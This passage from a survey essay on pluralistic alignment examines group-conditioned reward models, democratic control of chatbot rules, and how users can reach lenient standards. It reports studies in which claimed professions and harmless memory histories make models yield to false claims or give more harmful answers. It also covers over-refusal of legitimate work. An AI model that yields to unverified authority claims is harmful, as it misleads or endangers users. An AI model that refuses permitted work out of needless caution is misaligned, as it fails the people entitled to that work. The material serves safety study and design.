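If disagreement remains, somebody has to speak for a divided group. Suppose 55% of patients want chatbots to give dosing ranges to anyone and 45% don't. A developer that consults one patients' organization may hear only one side, in which case its choice of organization would determine the answer. Reporting the split is more honest, but it doesn't settle what the chatbot should do. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that the people affected could elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Either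 method lets patients choose who speaks for them, though the 45% might still lose every vote.

### Who draws the groups

How a developer groups raters affects which views it can detect. Rastogi and colleagues measured the ratio of agreement within a group to agreement with outsiders, where 1 means that membership makes no difference. For broad groups based on gender, age or ethnicity, the ratios ranged from 0.97 to 1.12, and only Black raters' ratio remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The ratio was 1.29 for Black millennials and 1.38 for Black members of Generation Z, and a developer that grouped raters only by age would have missed both results.

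Studying narrower groups requires more raters. The study had roughly one rater per image from each of its 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, too few to estimate what young Black women think of a particular image. Agreement is low even at a ratio of 1.38, because the public raters agreed only weakly overall.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods for modeling disagreement, warns that building demographic groups into a model can harden the boundaries between them and hide disagreement within them. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that people affected by a system should be able to contest its categories as well as its decisions. In the medicine example, patients might object to dividing people into "nurse" and "other" to decide who should get the figures, and think it matters more whether someone has cared for a person after an overdose. They couldn't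 express that through a menu with only those two options.

If people can redraw the groups, however, someone with enough traits to choose from could probably find a group whose majority favors the answer they want. Developers can reduce this risk if, before seeing the ratings, they hear objections to the categories and fix the groups for a given decision.

### The case for democratic control, and Himmelreich's case against it

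The democratic argument starts from doubt about what is right. Reasonable people disagree deeply about what a company's rules should be, so no company can prove that its rules are correct. Steingrüber and Baum argue that such a proof could justify imposing the rules. Without one, a fair public decision might justify them politically.

Some defenders add that large groups make better decisions. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if 1,001 people vote independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is wrong just as often. Steingrüber and Baum note that real votes seldom meet the theorem's conditions, and that the same argument could support an experts-only panel. The theorem also assumes there is a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the defenders' initial doubt about whether there is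 one.

They also raise two problems with the political justification. A vote needs rules, such as giving everyone an equal say, and some people may reasonably reject those rules. And people may agree on too little to guide a chatbot. Nearly everyone might agree that it shouldn't help someone poison a relative, yet still disagree about whether it should give dosing ranges.

Experts also have ways to decide under moral doubt, such as giving each moral view a probability and choosing the option with the highest average value. Suppose a company gives 60% to a view on which offering the figures is worth 10 points, and 40% to a view on which it is worth −20. The average is 6 − 8 = −2, so the company would withhold them, even though it thinks the permissive view is more likely to be right. But someone has to put the two views on a common scale, which is as difficult as comparing rewards between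 groups of raters.

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls for more people to take part directly in more decisions about AI. The paper makes five objections:

- These decisions don't create a need for legitimacy that wider participation would meet.
- Participation duplicates the work of existing institutions.
- It takes resources, which leads to injustices.
- It is morally short-sighted, so it overlooks some problems and creates others.
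- It is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it.

Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. For medicines, that could mean making drug regulators more accountable rather than assembling a panel of patients for every chatbot.

*The urban right to AI* (2026) answers similar objections about AI in public spaces. It responds to the objection about cost by saying that cities already pay for consultations on roads and buildings, and could spend more on consultations about riskier AI systems. It proposes that residents set the goals and the acceptable risks while experts work out the technical details, much like the division between access and safe doses in the medicine example. It concedes that organized interests can capture public bodies. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues,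 2025) accepts that democratization may have drawbacks, but calls eight common arguments against it misconceptions.

The case for participation is stronger for a city's cameras than for a chatbot, because residents can't easily avoid the cameras. So Himmelreich's first objection is stronger for a chatbot with many competitors. His second objection is strongest for medicines, since drug regulators already exist. It is weaker for political controversy, where many people would object to a government agency deciding what chatbots may say. A representative panel independent of both the government and the company has more to offer there.

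Steingrüber and Baum conclude that some uses may need both expert judgment and public participation. They leave open which parts of a decision experts should handle and which the public should.

### Responsibility for the choice of raters

A developer can also keep the decision for itself. Coyne's reasons are that a company has an interest in how its product responds, and that keeping control makes it clear who is to blame when something goes wrong. If raters decide, the company has some excuse for not intervening, and perhaps nobody is responsible.

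An obvious objection is that a few unelected people would set rules for millions. Coyne accepts that extension risks elitism and paternalism, and favors authority for high-impact decisions that need a democratic mandate. But a company can be accountable without making every judgment itself. For example, it can let a panel decide who should get dosing figures and still answer for how it chose the panel, what it asked them and whether it followed their decision.

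Companies might also use raters to avoid blame while keeping control. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", in which an organization hides its own part in a decision behind a process that seems independent. A company might remove everyone who disagrees with its staff, then announce that representatives of the public set its rules. Even jury learning, which Coyne classes as an example of authority, leaves the choice of jurors to whoever runs the forum, and a moderator who picks jurors to get a particular verdict is making the decision personally.

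Raters who really are free to decide can cause a different problem. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that general principles often conflict, which leaves raters to choose between them with little scrutiny. The paper warns of "alignment-washing", where published principles make a system look more ethical than it is. A company could point to its principles while its raters settled difficult cases by standards nobody had examined.

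Public participation can become a formality. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines official documents about a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, a police camera program in Detroit and surveillance rules in Oakland. It finds that agencies turned residents' input into meeting counts, coded comments and compliance reports, often without substantive effect on decisions, though Oakland was a partial exception. Because the evidence comes from documents, it shows more about how agencies recorded participation than about why officials made their choices.

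A company that claims its raters have authority could support the claim by committing in advance to follow their decisions and publishing every case in which it didn't. It would also have to show that it asked them the question it says they answered. For example, nurses who approve an unsafe dosing range share the blame, but if they approve an accurate range and the company then shows it to a child, the company is to blame because it never asked the nurses who should see the answer.

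## When users can choose a permissive group

In the medicine example, a user who picks "nurse" from a menu gets D, the dosing answer, even if most other raters would have withheld it. Every other group on the menu gives the user another chance to get a restricted answer, because they need to find only one permissive group, meaning one whose raters accept responses that most other raters would reject.

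### How the most lenient group sets the standard

Suppose a system gives response y to request x whenever y earns a higher reward than a refusal under the selected condition z. A user who can try every condition gets the response if

max over z of [r(x, y, z) − r(x, refusal, z)] > 0.

When users can switch between groups, the effective standard for each request is that of the most lenient group available. If one group accepts detailed questions about drugs and another accepts violent fiction, a user can get both, even if neither group would accept both.

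How much letting users choose a group loosens the rules depends on how much the groups' judgments overlap. Suppose five groups each accept 10% of borderline requests. If they all accept the same ones, users can still get only 10% accepted. If their judgments are independent, all five reject a request about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so users can get the other 41% accepted by choosing the right group for each request. With 20 independent groups, they can get 88% accepted.

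Real groups probably fall in between. Women and men, for example, judge most material alike, but on a borderline request a small difference can reverse a group's majority. Groups defined by how people judge would overlap less. In one set of chatbot safety ratings, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues found a cluster of raters with a high tolerance for offensive language, and anyone who wants offensive text would have an obvious reason to choose it.

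Having more conditions to choose from also gives users more chances to benefit from the reward model's mistakes. Imagine a model with 1,024 conditions, each of which accepts one in a thousand of the requests that every real group would reject. If the mistakes were independent, 64% of those requests would be accepted by at least one condition. The true figure would be lower, because conditions that share most of a model tend to make the same mistakes, but it would still rise with the number of conditions.

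Average results can hide the problem. If only 1% of users look for a lenient group, the overall refusal rate barely changes, even though the refusals were meant to stop those users.

### Choosing a group openly

The simplest way for users to reach a permissive group is to select it. They can also claim to belong to it, or have a history from which the system infers that they do. Kirk and colleagues warn that someone could personalize a model to mass-produce misogynistic comments, but they support this with argument rather than measurements.

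Reward models trained by Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest roughly how large the effect could be. On jailbreak prompts, the model trained only on helpfulness labels favored the harmful response about twice as often as the model trained on pooled labels. Letting users choose among real groups might make less difference, because the raters in that study were following different instructions.

### Claiming a profession

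A user can also type a claim such as "I'm a nurse" and hope that the system believes it. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, tested how claimed professions affect medical accuracy. They asked five open-weight models 500 medical questions and had simulated users assert a false answer as a layperson, a nurse, a medical student or a physician. In some trials the false claim came with the question, and in others it challenged a correct answer that the model had already given. Across 1.2 million trials, the models gave in at these rates:

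| Claimed role | False claim came with the question | False claim challenged a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 2.01% | 5.05% |
| Nurse | 2.24% | 5.77% |
| Medical student | 2.98% | 8.15% |
| Physician | 2.91% | 9.01% |

Based on the raw rates in the challenges, the models' odds of giving in to a physician were 1.9 times their odds of giving in to a layperson. The researchers report a larger ratio, 2.62, because they hold the question and model fixed. Averaging over questions with very different rates shrinks the ratio. The models also gave in to students more often than to nurses, so they weren't simply deferring to clinical experience.

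The effect varied widely between models. Claiming to be a physician raised the rate from 0.87% to 5.08% for one version of Qwen3 and from 0.33% to 0.50% for GPT-OSS-120B. However, GPT-OSS-120B also judged every response, including its own. Its judgments agreed closely with those of human raters on a sample of 480 trials. Supplying the correct answer in advance reduced the overall rate in the challenges only from 7.80% to 6.30%.

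Other experiments find that models respond to apparent expertise. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that mentioning a relevant profession strengthens a model's internal representation of the user as an expert. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on medical exam questions fell by 2 percentage points when the least expert endorser supported a wrong answer and by 36 when the most expert did.

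All of this concerns deference on facts. A model that accepts a physician's mistake about symptoms might still refuse to give that physician restricted information. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that four small open-weight models refused harmless but sensitive requests more often when unverifiable claims of authority were added, perhaps because the claims made the requests look more like those the models were trained to reject.

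### Histories that make a request look harmless

Some users may get a more lenient standard without trying to. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) built PS-Bench to test whether remembering ordinary details about a user weakens a chatbot's safeguards. They gave chatbots harmless conversation histories for ten invented people, covering topics such as hobbies, work and plans. They then sent harmful requests in eight categories, including self-harm and financial crime, and an automated judge counted the harmful answers.

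Memory raised the average rate of harmful answers for all five language models and all five memory systems:

| Language model | Without memory | With memory, lowest to highest of five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

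The paper's headline increases of 15.8% to 243.7% are relative to the rate without memory. In absolute terms, they are about 4 to 22 percentage points.

Guo and colleagues attribute this to "intent legitimation", in which a harmless history leads the model to assume a harmless purpose. To test this, they added conversations about a single theme, such as money trouble or depression, to the histories used with GPT-4o. Harmful answers increased mainly in the categories that matched the theme, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the result. In a separate test with requests tailored to each person, the largest increase was for an invented user who may need safeguards more than most people, because they had lost close family and friends and relied on the chatbot for emotional support.

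The researchers also tried a remedy on GPT-4o-mini. Before the model used any memories, the system flagged those that might seem to justify the request and added a reminder not to use them that way. Harmful answers fell by 19% to 32%, depending on the memory system. With two of the three systems, the model gave fewer harmful answers than it did without memory, which suggests that the reminder works partly as a general warning. With the third, the model also became noticeably worse at answering ordinary questions about the user.

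The histories and many of the requests were artificial, and the models are now old. Each harmful request also stood alone, so the test doesn't show what would happen over a longer conversation.

### What these tests leave open

PS-Bench and the studies of claimed expertise tested language models rather than conditioned reward models. The model read the claim or history as part of its input text, and no selector set a separate condition z.

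A conditioned system could be harder to fool if it sets z from a verified license. Typing "I'm a nurse" would then leave z unchanged, although the words would still reach the reward model as part of the request. If the system sets z from unverified claims, it could be much easier to fool. Claiming to be a physician raised one kind of error by about 4 percentage points, but a claim that changes z replaces the whole standard for judging responses.

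The experiments also don't measure how much real groups overlap in what they accept, how many users would look for a lenient group, or how often software that infers z would pick one. Overlap would be the easiest to study, because developers could score a fixed set of borderline requests under every condition and count those that at least one condition accepts.

### What a claim is worth

A selector should trust a claim less when more people make it falsely. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's users are nurses, all of whom say so, and 2% of the other users also claim to be nurses. Out of 10,000 users, 100 are nurses and 198 falsely claim to be, so only 34% of claimants are nurses. If checks reduce the accepted false claims from 2% to 0.1% of the other users, about 10 false claimants remain and 91% of accepted claimants are nurses.

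Whether 34% is good enough depends on what is at stake. Let B be the benefit of giving the answer to a real nurse and H the harm of giving it to a false claimant, on average. If a share p of claimants are genuine, giving them the answer does more good than harm when

H / B < p / (1 − p).

If 34% of the people who claim to be nurses really are, answering them does more good than harm only when the harm from each false claimant is less than about half the benefit to each nurse. If 91% are, the harm can be up to ten times the benefit. An unchecked claim may therefore be enough for a blunt answer about a common medicine, but not for information that could help someone kill.

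The share of false claims also depends on what people gain by making a claim. Once users learn that "I'm a nurse" unlocks an answer, more of them will say it. If 10% of the other users did so, only 9% of claimants would be nurses. A check can confirm who someone is but not what they intend, and a real nurse can still have a harmful purpose.

### Limits that no group can change

The most direct protection is a set of limits that apply whichever group or person is selected, like the upper two tiers of Kirk and colleagues' framework. These limits have to be enforced outside the conditioned reward model. If a forbidden response merely loses 5 points, it can still win when a group scores it 6 points higher than a refusal before the penalty. A safer system first removes every response that breaks the limits, without using z, and then picks the remaining response with the highest reward under z.

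PS-Bench suggests keeping reassuring personal details away from this check, because a sympathetic history might weaken it too. But excluding all context could make the check miss a harmful request that the user has spread over several messages. According to *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026), a German security blogger's account, the filters on two of Anthropic's Claude models already examine stored memories, files and search results as well as the user's message.

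These limits also hinder people with good reasons to ask. One of those filters flagged van de Meer's own work session as a cybersecurity risk and switched it to a weaker model. A broader limit blocks more misuse but also more legitimate work, and someone still has to decide how broad it should be.

### Conditioning on style alone

Developers could instead let users control only matters of taste. Kirk and colleagues suggest giving users complete freedom over tone and style, which they expect to create few risks. A lenient group could then make a chatbot ruder but couldn't make it more likely to give out dosing figures.

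However, a user's style preferences can affect which content a reward model favors. D is more detailed than R, the referral to a doctor, so a model that has learned that a user likes detail may score D higher even if it has no information about the user's profession.

One way to contain this is to write the reward as a shared part plus a personal part and keep the personal part between −b and b. Changing the condition can then shift the gap between two responses by at most 2b from its shared value. In the medicine example, the pooled gap is −0.32, which a personal preference could reverse if b were 0.5 but not if b were 0.1. But a shift of 0.2 is also too small for much personalization, since it would change an evenly balanced choice only from 50% to 55%. Nurses would also lose any benefit from conditioning on their profession.

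### Requiring several groups to agree

For risky requests, a system could require more than one group to accept the response. With five groups that each accept 10% of borderline requests, the rule has these effects:

| Groups that must accept | Share allowed if judgments are independent | Share allowed if all groups accept the same requests |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | 10% |
| At least two | 8% | 10% |
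| At least three | 0.9% | 10% |
| All five | 0.001% | 10% |

When groups judge independently, requiring just two of them to agree restores roughly the strictness of a single group. This protection depends on the groups being different, because two permissive groups with nearly the same members would almost always agree.

Requiring every group to agree gives each one a veto, including a group that objects to everything or one that raters have joined in order to give false ratings. It also defeats the purpose of conditioning when groups differ for good reasons. Most nurses prefer D and most other raters don't, so requiring both groups to accept D would withhold it from every nurse. Someone also has to decide which requests are risky enough for the rule to apply.

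### Verified access

Verified access keeps a more permissive standard for some people but makes them prove that they qualify. Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025), in *sudoLLM*, built a language model that answers restricted questions only for authorized users:

1. The system identifies the user from a login and looks up what they may see.
2. A small language model rewords every request. For authorized users, it takes its less common words mainly from one half of the vocabulary, and for everyone else it takes them from the other half.
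3. The main model has learned in training to tell the two apart. It answers restricted questions from authorized users and refuses the rest.

Because the system rewords requests after the login, a user can't gain access by typing a claim or copying an authorized user's wording.

Saha and colleagues used medical and legal questions as stand-ins for dangerous topics. With their method, GPT-4o refused at least 99.8% of unauthorized users' questions on every test set. When they trained it without the rewording, it refused only 1% to 48% on sets of questions unlike those in its training. The rewording lowered the share of authorized users' questions that GPT-4o answered by an average of 2.9 percentage points, but on one set of legal questions the share fell from 100% to 84.8%. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was less reliable, refusing 57% to 98% of unauthorized users' questions on the unfamiliar sets.

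The method gives no protection if someone steals a password. Saha and colleagues also warn that people could use a system like this to censor information or put ordinary knowledge behind a paywall.

AI companies already verify some users who work in computer security, where the same skill can help fix a flaw or exploit it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) describes three tiers of access for security professionals, with fewer automatic blocks than on the company's general models. Those general models block most cybersecurity work, and Anthropic acknowledges that they sometimes block harmless coding too. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviews applications itself and still blocks prohibited uses for all participants.

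OpenAI restricts access to an entire model. In November 2026 it introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a system for finding and fixing security flaws, and invited organizations to apply through its Daybreak program. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of concerns that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks. These programs control which models and safeguards a customer gets, and they don't need a conditioned reward model to do so.

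Verification has drawbacks even for people who pass. Anthropic has required participants to let it retain their data, which helps detect misuse but reduces privacy. Verification can also favor people who apply through an employer. An Anthropic help page lists all three tiers as open to organizations that use its API or Enterprise plan, but only the Defense Access tier as open to individuals, such as independent researchers.

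Whoever runs the checks also gains power over who can use a system, and may rely on a poor test of trustworthiness. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the US government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models in June 2026, and that Anthropic took both offline. OpenAI then limited a new model to customers the government had approved, but objected to making such a process the long-term default. Nationality is easy to check but reveals little about why someone wants to use a model. A foreign hospital's security team, for example, may have a better reason than many Americans.

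### The case against uniform caution

Refusing all claimants is the surest way to keep a permissive group's standard from people who would abuse it, but it can also fail the people who need that standard. In the example with 10,000 users, it stops 198 false claimants and turns away 100 nurses. Checks would stop all but about 10 of the false claimants. Even if a fifth of the nurses couldn't or wouldn't complete the checks, the other 80 would get their answer.

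Refusals also affect honest people differently from determined attackers. An attacker can switch to an open model whose restrictions someone has removed, but a nurse at work may have only the hospital's app. Van de Meer was luckier. He applied for verified access, passed an identity check and could resume his security work the same day. People who explained their professional purpose to the small models in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* would have been refused more often.

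Uniform caution can harm minorities even when they ask for nothing dangerous. A rule that blocks every slur also stops people from discussing a word their own community has reclaimed. Kirk and colleagues expect personalization to help people with dialects, disabilities or worldviews that general models serve poorly. A limit set for everyone by majority opinion could undo much of that benefit while looking neutral.

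Verified access works poorly here, because few people could prove membership of such a group and many would reasonably refuse to try. But proof also matters less when harm is weighed against benefit. If a false claim leads only to a frank discussion of a slur, the harm is usually small, so the system can accept the claim even when many claimants are lying. Strict checks make more sense for help with cyberattacks, where one false claimant could harm thousands of people. The medicine question falls between the two, and the right level of checking depends on how dangerous the drug is and how easily people can find the dose elsewhere.

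### Hearing only one's own group

Even when every response is safe, a model that always applies the judgment of a user's own group may do a milder harm by only confirming what that group already believes. Kirk and colleagues warn that this could reinforce individual biases and, across a society, deepen political divisions. They cite findings that WebGPT, an early question-answering system, mostly accepted the assumptions in users' questions, and that larger models trained on human feedback tended to repeat users' opinions. Their prediction about polarization is more speculative because it rests largely on analogies with social media.

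Strong reward training, which turned 42% into 4% in the medicine example, can also make a group look more unanimous than it is. If 60% of a group's raters prefer an answer that supports a policy and 40% prefer one that opposes it, the same training settings produce the supportive answer 98% of the time. A member of the group would almost never see the view that 40% of its raters prefer, let alone other groups' views.

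Users may not notice this problem because they like the answers, so their satisfaction is a poor test for it. Kirk and colleagues describe how the process can reinforce itself when people rate only the responses they see. A model that rarely presents an opposing view collects few ratings of it, so it has little chance to learn that some users would welcome it.

A pooled model isn't neutral either, since it can give everybody answers that confirm the majority's views. It would be better to separate the parts of an answer that should depend on the group from those that shouldn't. Kirk and colleagues point out that a user can want examples from their own culture and still value a balanced account of other views. On a contested policy, a system could use familiar examples and present the main arguments from several groups. But on a factual question, such as what dose is safe, giving right and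 wrong answers equal weight could be more dangerous than a one-sided reply.
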